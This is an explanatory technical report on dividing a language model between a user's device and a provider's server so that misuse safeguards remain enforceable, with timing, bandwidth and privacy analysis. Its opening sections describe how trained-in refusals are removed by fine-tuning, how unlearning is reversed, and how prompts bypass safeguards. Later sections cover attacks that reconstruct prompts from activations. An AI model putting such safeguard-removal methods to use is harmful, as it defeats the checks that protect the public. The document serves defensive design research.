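# Splitting a model between client and server to keep safeguards enforceable

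## Why safeguards are lost when a model is downloaded

Companies that train large AI models offer them to users in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and answer requests over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and block customers who persist in it. Others publish an open-weight model, a file that anyone may download and run. Users then gain privacy, independence and the freedom to modify the model, but the company permanently loses the ability to monitor its use or block people who misuse it.

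Some arrangements fall between hosting a model and publishing it. In these, the user's machine, the client, does some or all of the computing but never holds a readable copy of the whole model. Engineers designed most of them to protect trade secrets or to keep users' data private. Much less research has addressed the newer question of whether they can also keep safeguards against misuse in place on a machine that the provider does not control.

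### What the user downloads

A language model is a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network as layers of small processing units joined by connections, each with a number, called a weight, that gives its strength. Training adjusts the weights over enormous quantities of data so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the weights are the result. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

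To answer a request, the software cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. The first layer combines these numbers with its own weights and passes new lists to the second layer, which does the same, and so on to the end. The lists that travel from layer to layer are the activations. If h₀ stands for the numbers that represent the text, and W₁, W₂ and so on for the weights of successive layers, the computation is a chain:

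h₁ = f₁(h₀, W₁), h₂ = f₂(h₁, W₂), … , h_L = f_L(h_{L−1}, W_L)

A final step turns h_L into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text, and runs the chain again to get the next. So an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through all the layers.

An engineer can split the chain of layers between machines at any point. Layer 20, for example, needs only its own weights and the activations from layer 19, whichever machine computed them. But a person who has all the weights can run the whole chain alone and change any weight or activation in it.

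### Two kinds of safeguard

A safeguard here means any measure against misuse. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, so a downloaded copy of the model includes them. They train the model on human ratings of its answers so that it learns to refuse dangerous requests. They also attack their own model and train it to withstand the attacks. Some also remove hazardous material from the training data beforehand.

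Other safeguards are built around the model. A provider can screen prompts and answers with a separate filter, inspect the model's internal activations while it runs, log what users do, and stop the system when something looks wrong. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists further measures that only a host can take: limiting request rates, investigating abuse, revoking accounts, updating safeguards and, as a last resort, discontinuing the model.

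Downloading a model removes the safeguards around it at once. A filter is a separate program, and a user who runs the model on a private machine can leave it off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable. Account bans and rate limits no longer work either. The paper also compares two OpenAI models to show that a developer cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of these options as permanent. Filters shipped with a download still help somewhat against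 accidents and casual misuse, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, but anyone who wants to remove them can.

A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards built into its weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, a company that publishes its models, write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. But the user can train the model too. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of new examples, can remove refusals in much the same way the developer instilled them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023) that suggests why this takes little training. Fine-tuning seldom changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and further fine-tuning can quickly bring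 back an ability the wrapper covered.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with poor results so far. Casper and colleagues report that papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defences on equal terms, attributes part of the confusion to the use of different attacks and measures in each paper. "Unlearning", a family of methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model, has fared no better. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites work that reversed it with fewer than 100 examples. Even a defence that held for thousands of steps might give little protection, since Casper and colleagues note that an attack of that length can take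 minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Those costs rise with the size of the model. Few people own the hardware to run or retrain the largest open-weight models, so Tse and colleagues think the direct risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced groups. But one such group can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on that download site in July 2026 whose tags advertised missing safeguards. He also reports a test by the AI company Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, with its restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request. The count measures availability, not harm, and people who make removal tools told him that a stripped model need not be used for anything bad. But it is strong evidence that trained-in refusals can be removed after a download.

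Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data is the most hopeful exception, because fine-tuning cannot restore an ability the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues report a finding from *Deep Ignorance* that filtering can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this. It attributes the result to the particular way the experimenters represented the model's weights, and reproduces the apparent resistance in an unfiltered model with few resources. Casper and colleagues had already noted that the filtered model could still answer questions on biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

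Even if filtering works as well as its advocates hope, it takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A provider that wants to offer a capable model but refuse certain uses instead needs an enforceable safeguard, meaning one that users cannot remove without losing some of the model's ability. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a safeguard for open weights.

### Why people still want local computing

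Many users have good reasons to object to hosting every model, even though hosting keeps much more control. A hospital or law firm may be unwilling or unable to send its records to another company's servers, and some places have no reliable connection at all. Bengio and colleagues mention developers who adapt open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, work that companies with a global market may never take up. A small team can also build on a model that it could never afford to train. AISI adds that a downloaded model is a dependable base, since no provider can alter or retire it. Safety researchers need the weights too, because some studies of how a model works inside are impossible through a service that returns only text.

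These goals require different kinds of access. Privacy requires that the prompt stay on the user's machine or be unreadable elsewhere. Offline use requires the whole computation to run locally, but the user doesn't need to be able to read the weights. Studying a model's internals or modifying it freely generally requires readable weights. Withholding some weights can therefore satisfy some of these users but will disappoint others.

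### Three arrangements in between

In the first arrangement, the provider's server holds part of the model. The client computes some layers and sends the activations over the network to the server, which computes the remaining layers. Engineers call this split inference. It requires a connection, so the model can't be used offline. The weights the user can read are the exposed part of the model, and the weights the provider keeps are the withheld part. Casper and colleagues observe that most research on such splits has aimed to fit large models onto small devices or to keep users' inputs private from the developer, rather than to enforce safeguards.

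The second arrangement puts the withheld part on the user's own machine, inside protected hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change the code and data inside. Most of the model could run on an ordinary chip and a small but necessary part in the TEE, so the design could work offline. However, the user would have physical possession of the hardware that is meant to keep them out.

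In the third arrangement, protected hardware holds the entire model, and the provider sends the weights only to machines that first prove what software they are running. The proof is called remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software it has loaded. The provider can check the signature before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and could require the approved software to include a filter. Hardware locking is a related idea that ties a model to specific secure hardware. Casper and colleagues expect it to help safety only in niche applications. Tse and colleagues call encrypting weights with keys managed on the chip promising, but say nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of a frontier model.

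None of these counts as an open-weight release, because the user cannot run the full model independently. Casper and colleagues treat them as stages before such a release, when a developer can watch for problems before publishing everything. A provider that wants lasting enforcement would have to remain at the intermediate stage. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists TEEs, rate limits and access controls among the measures that become largely irrelevant once the weights are public, and a single readable copy in circulation is enough to cause this.

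### Three questions for every design

If the layers on the user's machine can already do most of what the full model does, a user bent on misuse can ignore the server or the TEE. The exposed part should therefore be of little use alone, and the natural comparison is with the best model the same user could download freely. Those models keep improving. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an AISI estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. An exposed part weaker than the best open models gives an attacker nothing new, but one close to the full frontier model gives away most of what the provider meant to withhold.

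A user may be able to replace the withheld part without obtaining its original weights, by observing its inputs and outputs and training a substitute that restores the ability. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem how much work this takes as the model grows and as the provider withholds more of it.

Whoever runs the withheld part of the model may not see enough to apply a safeguard. A server that computes the last few layers receives activations instead of the user's text, so it has to detect dangerous requests from those activations. Protecting users' privacy can therefore conflict with enforcing safeguards, because a method that hides prompts from the server may also hide them from the filter. If the withheld part runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the user's side, the provider sees nothing by default, and the software inside the TEE has to do any checking.

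A design can do well on the first two questions and fail the third, which much of the published work does not address. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025), for example, gives formal definitions for releasing a model that people can run locally without access to the raw weights. Its stated concern is intellectual property, and its definitions cover weight recovery, weight leakage and efficient inference, so a scheme could meet all of them even if the model helps with any request.

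Keeping the weights secret is necessary for enforcement, since a user who has them all can remove whatever safeguards the developer put in or around the model, but it is not sufficient. Secrecy prevents a user from privately retraining the model to remove its refusals, but the user may still get past them with a carefully worded prompt. Using developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers given ten attempts bypassed the safeguards about half the time through wording alone. A host can notice the failed attempts and close the account. If the model instead runs in a sealed processor that the attacker has, the attacker can try thousands of times unless the software inside limits or reports the attempts.

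## How a device and a server share the work

A client and a server can split text generation by layers, with each machine holding part of one model and every token passing through both machines. They can also split it by tokens, with a small but complete model on the client proposing the next few tokens and a large one on the server accepting or replacing them. Experiments on both methods measure speed, memory and traffic rather than the strength of any safeguard, but using either method for control would place the same demands on the provider and its users.

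### Split learning

Division by layers began as a way to train. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, wanted organizations such as hospitals to train a network on a powerful outside computer without handing over their records. They call the owner of the data Alice and the owner of the computer Bob. Alice holds the early layers of the network and Bob holds the rest. A training step goes as follows:

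1. Alice runs an example through her layers. She sends Bob the activations that come out, along with the label, which is the correct answer for that example.
2. Bob runs the activations through his layers and compares the output with the label.
3. Bob works backward from the error to compute gradients, numbers that show how a small change in each weight or activation would change the error. He uses them to adjust his own weights.
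4. Bob sends Alice the gradients for the activations she sent. She continues the backward calculation through her layers and adjusts her weights too.

Splitting the training this way produces the same network as training on one machine. If F_a stands for Alice's layers and F_b for Bob's, the undivided network also computes F_b(F_a(x)), and the chain rule lets the backward calculation pause and resume at any layer. The split adds communication between the two machines but does not reduce accuracy.

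Gupta and Raskar also required Bob to keep some of the weights needed to use the finished network, so Alice can't run it without him. The original design therefore already had an exposed part and a withheld part, though the requirement concerned control of the model rather than misuse.

*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, uses the term "cut layer" for the last layer on the client's side. It also describes a U-shaped version for sensitive labels, such as whether a patient has a disease, in which the client holds both the model's first and last layers. The server sends its activations back to the client, which computes the error against labels that never leave its machine.

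In one comparison, 100 clients trained an image classifier together. Each client needed 0.15 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations) under split learning, against 29.4 under federated learning, in which every client trains a copy of the whole network. The effect on traffic depended on the number of clients. In a test with a different network, split learning used 6 GB per client with 100 clients, against 3 GB for federated learning, but with 500 clients it used 1.2 GB against 2.4 GB. The saving in computing was due largely to the kind of network, since the early layers of image classifiers have few weights. The layers of a language model are mostly the same size, so a client's share of the work there depends on how many layers it holds.

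The U shape is also more important for language models, because the label for each token is the next token of the text. A client that sends its labels therefore also sends its data, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. Keeping the labels on the client doubles the traffic, because activations and gradients each cross the network twice in every training step.

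### Where to cut a trained model

Split inference keeps the forward half of this procedure. No gradients return to the client, which removes one source of information about the server's weights. The provider can place the first layers on the client, the last layers, or both, and the choice determines which text the server receives:

- **First layers on the client.** The client turns the prompt into activations and sends those. The server finishes the computation, picks the next token and sends it back. It therefore has the answer in plain text but not the prompt.
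- **Last layers on the client.** The client sends the prompt as tokens and receives activations, from which it picks the next token. It then has to send that token to the server to get the one after it, so the server receives both the prompt and the answer.
- **Both ends on the client.** Only activations cross the network, in both directions. The server receives no plain text, although activations can still reveal a good deal of it.

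Earlier work on such splits tended to aim at saving energy or computation on the client. *SplitLLM* (Mudvari, Jiang and Tassiulas, 2024) aims to reduce the server's workload instead. Its algorithm assigns as many layers to the client as it can while still meeting a response deadline, based on the speed of both machines and the connection between them. In experiments, it reduced the server's workload by about a third. However, it assigns layers based on speed and doesn't account for which ones need to stay secret.

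### One token's trip across the network

In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) put both ends of a model on the client and tested the split over the public internet. The client used an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, and the server used a rented A100, a data-center chip. The main test used Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights in 32 layers. The client kept the first two layers, the last two, and the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The server ran the 28 layers in between.

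To produce each token, the client looks up the numbers that represent the previous token and runs them through the model's first two layers. It sends the resulting activations to the server, which runs the next 28 layers and returns new activations. The client then runs the last two layers, scores every token in the vocabulary and picks one. Each layer also uses information about all the earlier tokens, so each machine stores intermediate results for its own layers in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text. Cunningham keeps the server's part of the cache on the server, so the machines only have to send each other the newest token's activations.

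Those activations are small. Mistral 7B passes 4,096 numbers per token from layer to layer, which take up about 8 KB at two bytes each. An answer of 500 tokens moves roughly 4 MB in each direction, which an ordinary home connection handles easily. A prompt is more demanding because all its tokens go at once. A prompt of 1,000 tokens becomes about 8 MB of activations, some 2,000 times the size of the same tokens sent as four-byte numbers. At an upload speed of 50 megabits a second, sending them delays the start of the answer by about 1.3 seconds.

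During generation, delay matters much more than the amount of data sent. The client can't start on a token until it knows the previous one, so every token takes a full round trip, which is the time for a message to reach the server plus the time for the reply to come back. If the round trip is 80 milliseconds, the system can produce at most 1/0.08 = 12.5 tokens a second, even if both machines compute instantly.

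Cunningham measured 8.3 tokens a second with the model split between client and server. Each token took about 120 milliseconds, of which the network took 77, the client's layers 26 and the server's layers 16. The same graphics card running the whole model generated about 39 tokens a second. A 500-token answer therefore takes a minute with the split and 13 seconds without it.

Some of that loss looks avoidable. At 39 tokens a second, the card gets through all 32 layers in about 26 milliseconds, which is how long it took to run four layers in the split system. Most of the client's time there must have gone to overhead rather than arithmetic. The network delay is harder to reduce. Cunningham's timing model predicts 15.9 tokens a second with a 20-millisecond round trip, which requires a server in the same region, and 5.2 tokens a second with a 150-millisecond round trip. Physical distance doesn't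 reliably predict the delay. One cloud company routed all its traffic through intermediate machines in another state, which raised the round trip to 200–400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens a second.

The paper also reports 10.9 tokens a second from another provider with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds. That speed is hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown, since 80 milliseconds of network time and 26 of client computing already limit it to 9.4 tokens a second. The lower speeds are safer to rely on because they come with detailed timings.

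Splitting the model reduces the memory needed on the user's device. Mistral 7B takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, but the client needed only 2.0 GB. For the 40-layer Mistral NeMo 12B, the client needed 4.9 GB, largely because that model's vocabulary is four times as large, which makes its tables bigger. The larger model ran at 8.0 tokens a second, almost as fast as the smaller one, because both spent most of their time waiting for the network. Cunningham estimates 6 to 7 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights and 3 to 5 for one with 405 billion, which would occupy 20 to 36 GB on the client. These estimates are projections from two much smaller models of the same family.

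Cunningham's purpose was privacy, so he treats the server as untrusted and wants to keep the client's layers secret from it. A provider enforcing a safeguard would be in nearly the reverse position, knowing every layer and trying to keep the middle ones from the user. The timings apply in both cases because the same numbers cross the same network.

Generating several tokens in each round trip can reduce the delay. Cunningham tried lookahead decoding, in which the software guesses short runs of tokens from patterns in its earlier computation and checks them together. The best setting produced an average of 1.21 tokens per trip and raised the speed only a little, from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens a second. With slightly longer runs, the speed reached 10.5 tokens a second for computer code, which is repetitive, but creative writing was a little slower than with no guessing.

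### A small model drafts and a large one checks

Better guesses require a model. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced speculative decoding to speed up generation on a single machine. To produce one token, a chip has to read all of a model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The chip could process several tokens in the same pass for little extra time if they were available in advance, so a much smaller "draft" model guesses them.

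The draft model writes g tokens, one after another. The large model, called the target, then computes its own probabilities for all positions in a single pass. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the target gives it probability p, the system accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, in proportion to p − q. If it accepts every token, it samples one more from the probabilities the target has already computed.

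A small example shows why this rule works. Only "yes" or "no" can come next, and the draft model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the target model gives 0.6 and 0.4. The system keeps a drafted "yes" with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so "yes" appears in the output 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the time. It always keeps a drafted "no", which contributes 0.2. In the remaining 0.2 of cases, it rejects a "yes" and replaces it with "no", which brings "no" to 0.4 and makes the output match the target's probabilities exactly. Leviathan and colleagues prove that this holds for any pair of models, so a poor draft model slows the system without lowering the quality of its output.

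The chance that a drafted token survives is the acceptance rate, a. In the example it is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If it is the same at every position, the expected number of tokens per round is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and g = 4, this comes to about 3.4 tokens per round. Each token added to the draft increases the yield by less, because a rejection discards every token after it. With no limit on draft length, the yield would be 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 tokens per round on average.

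Several research groups have since put the draft model on the user's device and left the target on a server. This is much better for enforcement than splitting the layers, because the user holds none of the target's weights. The server also needs the prompt and every accepted token to run the target, so the provider can filter, log and refuse requests as in an ordinary hosted service, but users gain no privacy for their prompts.

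The small model is no easier to control than any other open-weight model, so a safeguard on the server applies only to what the large model adds.

### When drafting on the device saves time

An ordinary hosted model streams its answer, so the user waits for the network once. A client that drafts has to wait in every round. Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati (2026), in *Speculation at a Distance*, worked out when the extra tokens make up for this. Let t be the server's time to generate one token, and assume that checking a draft takes about as long. If t_d is the client's time to draft one token and E the expected number of tokens per round, drafting on the device is faster only when

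round trip < t × (E − 1) − g × t_d

The table gives the longest round trip that satisfies this condition for drafts of five tokens at 10 milliseconds each.

| Server's time per token | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.85 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 47 ms | 144 ms | 265 ms | 319 ms |
| 50 ms | never | 47 ms | 108 ms | 134 ms |
| 30 ms | never | 8 ms | 45 ms | 61 ms |
| 20 ms | never | never | 13 ms | 24 ms |

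The faster the server, the less time the draft model can save. With the 80-millisecond round trip in Cunningham's test and a server that takes 50 milliseconds per token, the draft model would need an acceptance rate of about 0.8 to break even. If the server takes 30 milliseconds per token, even a rate of 0.9 is too low.

Lyu and colleagues argue that the proper comparison is with a provider running both models on its own server. This involves the same computation without the repeated network delay, so it is always faster than a client that stops to wait for each reply. A client that drafts its next tokens while it waits can be faster than the server, but only if the round trip is shorter than the drafting time, which is 50 milliseconds in their example. They found no published system that was faster with a round trip longer than its drafting time. SpecEdge, which drafts on consumer graphics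 cards, took 36.5 milliseconds per token over a short connection, compared with 42.4 for drafting on the server. With a round trip of 65 milliseconds, it took 44.5, which is slower than drafting on the server.

Drafting works less well on weak devices. Venkatesha, Kundu and Panda (2025), in *Fast and Cost-effective Speculative Edge-Cloud Decoding with Early Exits*, used a Jetson Nano, a small computer board with 4 GB of memory, to draft for an A100 server. The board needed more than 300 milliseconds to write four tokens with a draft model of 68 million weights, and 1.6 seconds with one of 160 million. Basic drafting on the device was slower than leaving everything to the server for two of the three pairs of models, and 1.34 times as fast for the third. The server took about half a second per check, ten times the 50 milliseconds that Lyu and colleagues treat as standard, so drafting on the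 board would have compared even less favorably with a faster server.

More recent designs hide part of the delay. In *SpecRelay* (2026), from researchers at Georgia Tech and Apple, the client keeps sending drafts before the server has replied to earlier ones. Each draft is a tree of possible continuations, and the server discards those that no longer fit the accepted text without running the target model on them. The client was an RTX 4090 running a draft model with 1.7 billion weights, and the target model had 14 billion. On a mixed set of questions, adding half a second of delay slowed an existing design that waits for each reply from 52 tokens a second to 12.5, and slowed *SpecRelay* from about 61 to about 18.

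With 100 milliseconds of added delay, the new method produced about 42 tokens a second. Cunningham projects 7 tokens a second for splitting the layers of a 7-billion-weight model over a similar connection. The hardware differs, but most of the gap comes from the number of round trips per token. *SpecRelay* reports speedups of up to 1.5 times from this scheduling, but they are relative to the other device-and-server design. The comparison with drafting on the server is less favorable.

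### What has to cross the network in each round

Token splits can use very little bandwidth. In its main tests, *SpecRelay* always picks the target model's top-scoring token, so the server only has to check whether each guess matches it. The client uploads about 3 KB per draft tree and receives about 0.1 KB in return, and no activations cross the network.

Sampling from the target's probabilities, as most chatbots do, is harder. To choose a replacement for a rejected token, one machine has to compare the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary. Simple designs therefore upload the draft model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AsymSpec*, calculated that this requires 1.16 MiB for a four-token draft from a Qwen3 model, which has a vocabulary of 151,936. Uploading that much at 50 megabits a second takes about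 a fifth of a second and yields at most five tokens. Splitting the layers of a model the size of Mistral 7B would need about 40 KB for five tokens.

Their solution relies on the acceptance rule. The server needs only p and q for the one token the client drafted, so the client uploads just that token and a single probability, which take a few bytes. If the server rejects the token, it sends some of its own top probabilities to the client, which works out the replacement. In tests with many simultaneous requests, total output stayed at around 440 tokens a second as upload speeds fell from 250 to 50 megabits a second, while the output of three competing systems fell by between 71% and 79%. The drawback for a provider is that the client receives some of the target's probabilities, which reveal more about the model than its text does and can help someone trying to copy it.

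Ordinary commercial services do not support any of this. Lyu and colleagues note that closed services generally report probabilities only for tokens their own model generated, not for tokens a customer proposes. Venkatesha and colleagues estimated that drafting on the device could cut customers' bills by about half, for example from $540 to $270 for a million requests to a 72-billion-weight model. The estimate assumes that a provider would sell checks at a low price. Lyu and colleagues reply that such a price would undercut the provider's own sales of generated text, so only a provider with some other reason to involve the user's device would be likely to offer it.

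### How much computing the user contributes

Running some of the layers on the client reduces the server's work. In Cunningham's test, the client ran four of the 32 layers, or an eighth, and the clients in *SplitLLM* took over about a third of the server's load. But users can read and alter any layer that runs on the client, so each layer a provider moves there leaves it with less of the model to withhold.

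Drafting usually doesn't reduce the server's arithmetic. The target model still runs all its layers on every token in the answer, and also on the guesses it rejects. With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and drafts of four tokens, it processes five positions per round to produce 3.4 tokens, about 1.5 times the arithmetic of plain generation. Leviathan and colleagues list factors of 1.1 to 1.6 across a range of settings. A poor draft model wastes computation on the server as well as on the user's device, and in their survey *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also name sensitivity to draft quality as a weakness of this kind of cooperation.

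The server saves time because it reads its weights once per round rather than once per token. While one client is drafting, it can check drafts from others. Lyu and colleagues calculate that moving the draft model from the server to users' devices lets the server handle up to 1 + g × t_d/t_v times as many users at the same speed, where g is the number of tokens in each draft, t_d is the time to draft one token, and t_v is the time for one check. With five-token drafts, 10 milliseconds per drafted token and 50 milliseconds per check, the server can handle up to twice as many users. SpecEdge reported a gain of 2.22 times in practice. The benefit shrinks as drafting on the server takes less time, and newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 can predict several tokens ahead without a separate draft model. When a server handles many short requests at once, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and drafting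 can lose its advantage over plain generation.

Users contribute the most when their device answers a question alone. *SpecRelay* includes a router that predicts, for each question, whether the small model would answer correctly and how long the device and the server would each take. On the mixed set of questions, the router sent 68% to the server when there was no added delay and 43% when there was a half-second delay. Overall accuracy stayed at the large model's 79.6% in both cases. The provider receives no data from questions that stay on the device, so its filters and account bans don't affect them.

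## What the server can check when part of the model runs elsewhere

A provider can only screen what reaches its server. In an ordinary hosted service, that is the whole conversation, as text. When the client runs some of the layers, part of the conversation may reach the server as activations, and in some splits the client picks each token of the answer. Which content-based safeguards the provider can use therefore depends on the split, but safeguards that only require control over the service work in every split.

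### What each split leaves to the server

The table compares three ways to divide a model, assuming that the client follows the agreed procedure.

| Layers on the client | Prompt reaches the server as | Answer reaches the server as | Who picks the tokens | What a text filter can screen | What the server can log | Rate-limit, refuse or cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | activations | text | server | answer only | answer as text, prompt as activations | yes |
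| Last | text | text | client | prompt and answer | both as text | yes |
| Both ends | activations | activations | client | nothing | activations only | yes |

The last column is the same for every split because each new token needs the server's layers. The server can count tokens, stop an answer partway through and refuse a banned account without access to the text. The provider can also change the server's layers for every user at once. A banned user keeps the client's layers, so how well a ban works depends on how useful those layers are without the server's.

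Filters are less dependable. If the client runs only the last layers, the server can use the same filters as an ordinary host. If the client runs only the first layers, the server can screen the answer but not the prompt. This may catch dangerous instructions as the model generates them, but it could miss a request whose answer looks harmless on its own, such as a short piece of code or a plain "yes". If the client runs both the first and last layers, the server has no text to filter.

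An ordinary host can generate a whole answer and screen it before releasing it. None of the three splits allows this, since the client either picks each token or has to process it in its first layers before the system can produce the next. A filter can stop an answer partway but can't hold back the part already delivered. Refusals trained into the model are also weaker when the client picks the tokens, because the client can pick a token other than the one the model scores highest.

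Logging activations takes much more storage than logging text. For a model the size of Mistral 7B, the activations for a million prompts of 1,000 tokens would fill 8 terabytes, while the tokens would fill 4 gigabytes. The log is still useful if the provider can turn the activations back into text, which most research on the privacy of split models has tried to do.

### Early attacks on split training

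The first attacks were on split learning, in which the server returns gradients to the client during training. Most of the early experiments used images, and the attacker was a server trying to rebuild the client's private data.

*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes an active method, the feature-space hijacking attack. The server returns gradients that gradually push the client's layers to produce activations the server can already turn back into images, instead of gradients that serve the agreed task. This ruins the client's model, and a client can detect the attack. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) tested one detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, which measures how similar the returned gradients are to each other and halts training if the similarity falls below a threshold.

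Passive attacks do not alter the training and are harder to notice. Of the early ones, UnSplit required knowledge of the design of the client's layers and worked only on simple networks, and PCAT needed some of the private data. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* describes an attack that needs neither the design nor private data. The server trains an imitation of the client's layers on public images of a similar kind until the two produce similar activations, then trains a second network to turn those activations back into images. On photographs of celebrities, the attack's reconstructions scored 17.1 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 12.1 for PCAT and 8.7 for UnSplit. The scale is logarithmic, so the 5-decibel gain over PCAT means the squared error was roughly a third as large.

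Hijacking has no direct counterpart in split inference, because the client receives no gradients. Passive reconstruction does have one, and it would be easier for a provider than it was for these attackers, because the provider made the client's layers and knows all their weights.

### Do activations identify the prompt?

A language model discards a good deal of information on the way to choosing a token, so two prompts might conceivably produce the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Let r(s; θ) stand for the final activations at the last token of a prompt s in a model with weights θ. Their theorem is that, with probability one over the random weights with which training starts,

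s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to a fixed length, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take two different prompts and define h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², the squared distance between their activations. The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0.
2. The standard components of a language model are real-analytic functions, a very smooth kind. A real-analytic h is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.
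3. For any two prompts, one can choose weights by hand that give them different activations. So h is not zero everywhere.
4. Random starting weights therefore produce a collision with probability zero. Since the number of prompts up to a fixed length is finite, this holds for all pairs at once.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore creates no collisions.

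The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but actual models store them with limited precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization, which rounds numbers to save memory, as one way to produce collisions, though they found none in billions of comparisons on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also sketches an extension from activations to next-token probabilities, which almost surely identify the prompt as well.

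So in principle, a server that receives only activations has all the information a text filter would have, but the theorem does not guarantee that the server can use it. Activations from two different prompts can differ by a tiny amount, and knowing that only one prompt fits an activation does not reveal which one.

### Recovering prompts in practice

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt. It needs the activations at every position in the text, which a client sends in split inference. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can identify the tokens in order.

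*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, May 2026) describes a simpler method that works on all the tokens together. It searches for inputs that make the client's layers produce the observed activations, then converts each input to the nearest real token. The paper assumes a server that follows the procedure, knows all the model's weights and tries to read the prompt. In the tests, the client ran the first five layers of six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 30 billion weights) and four Falcon3 models (1 to 10 billion). The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general questions averaging 36 tokens, and iCliniq, a set of medical consultations averaging 112.

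The method recovered more than 98% of the prompt's tokens from every Qwen3 model, and about 99.5% from the 30-billion-parameter model on both sets. The lowest recovery rate was 92%, for the smallest Falcon3 model. Larger Falcon3 models leaked more, so a provider can't rely on model size to protect users' prompts.

Moving the split deeper into the model made the attack somewhat less successful. Fan and Wang tested this on the smallest Qwen3 model, setting the weaker half of the activations to zero because the attack would otherwise have succeeded almost perfectly everywhere. It recovered 99% of the tokens in the general questions with two layers on the client and 70% with seven. For the medical questions, it recovered 76% with seven layers. Fan and Wang suggest that each layer discards some information and also makes the search harder, but the experiment can't separate these causes. It also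 doesn't show how well the attack works halfway through a large model.

Politis and Pappas (*LLM-Attack Suite*, 2026) split a much older model, GPT-2, after its third or sixth layer and attacked 32-token passages from Wikipedia. Using only the activations, their method recovered 97.4% of tokens at the third layer and 94.2% at the sixth. It recovered every token correctly in 43% of passages at the third layer but only 14% at the sixth. Adding the gradients that a server has during training raised that 14% to 38%. Two splits with similar token recovery can therefore differ widely in how many complete documents leak.

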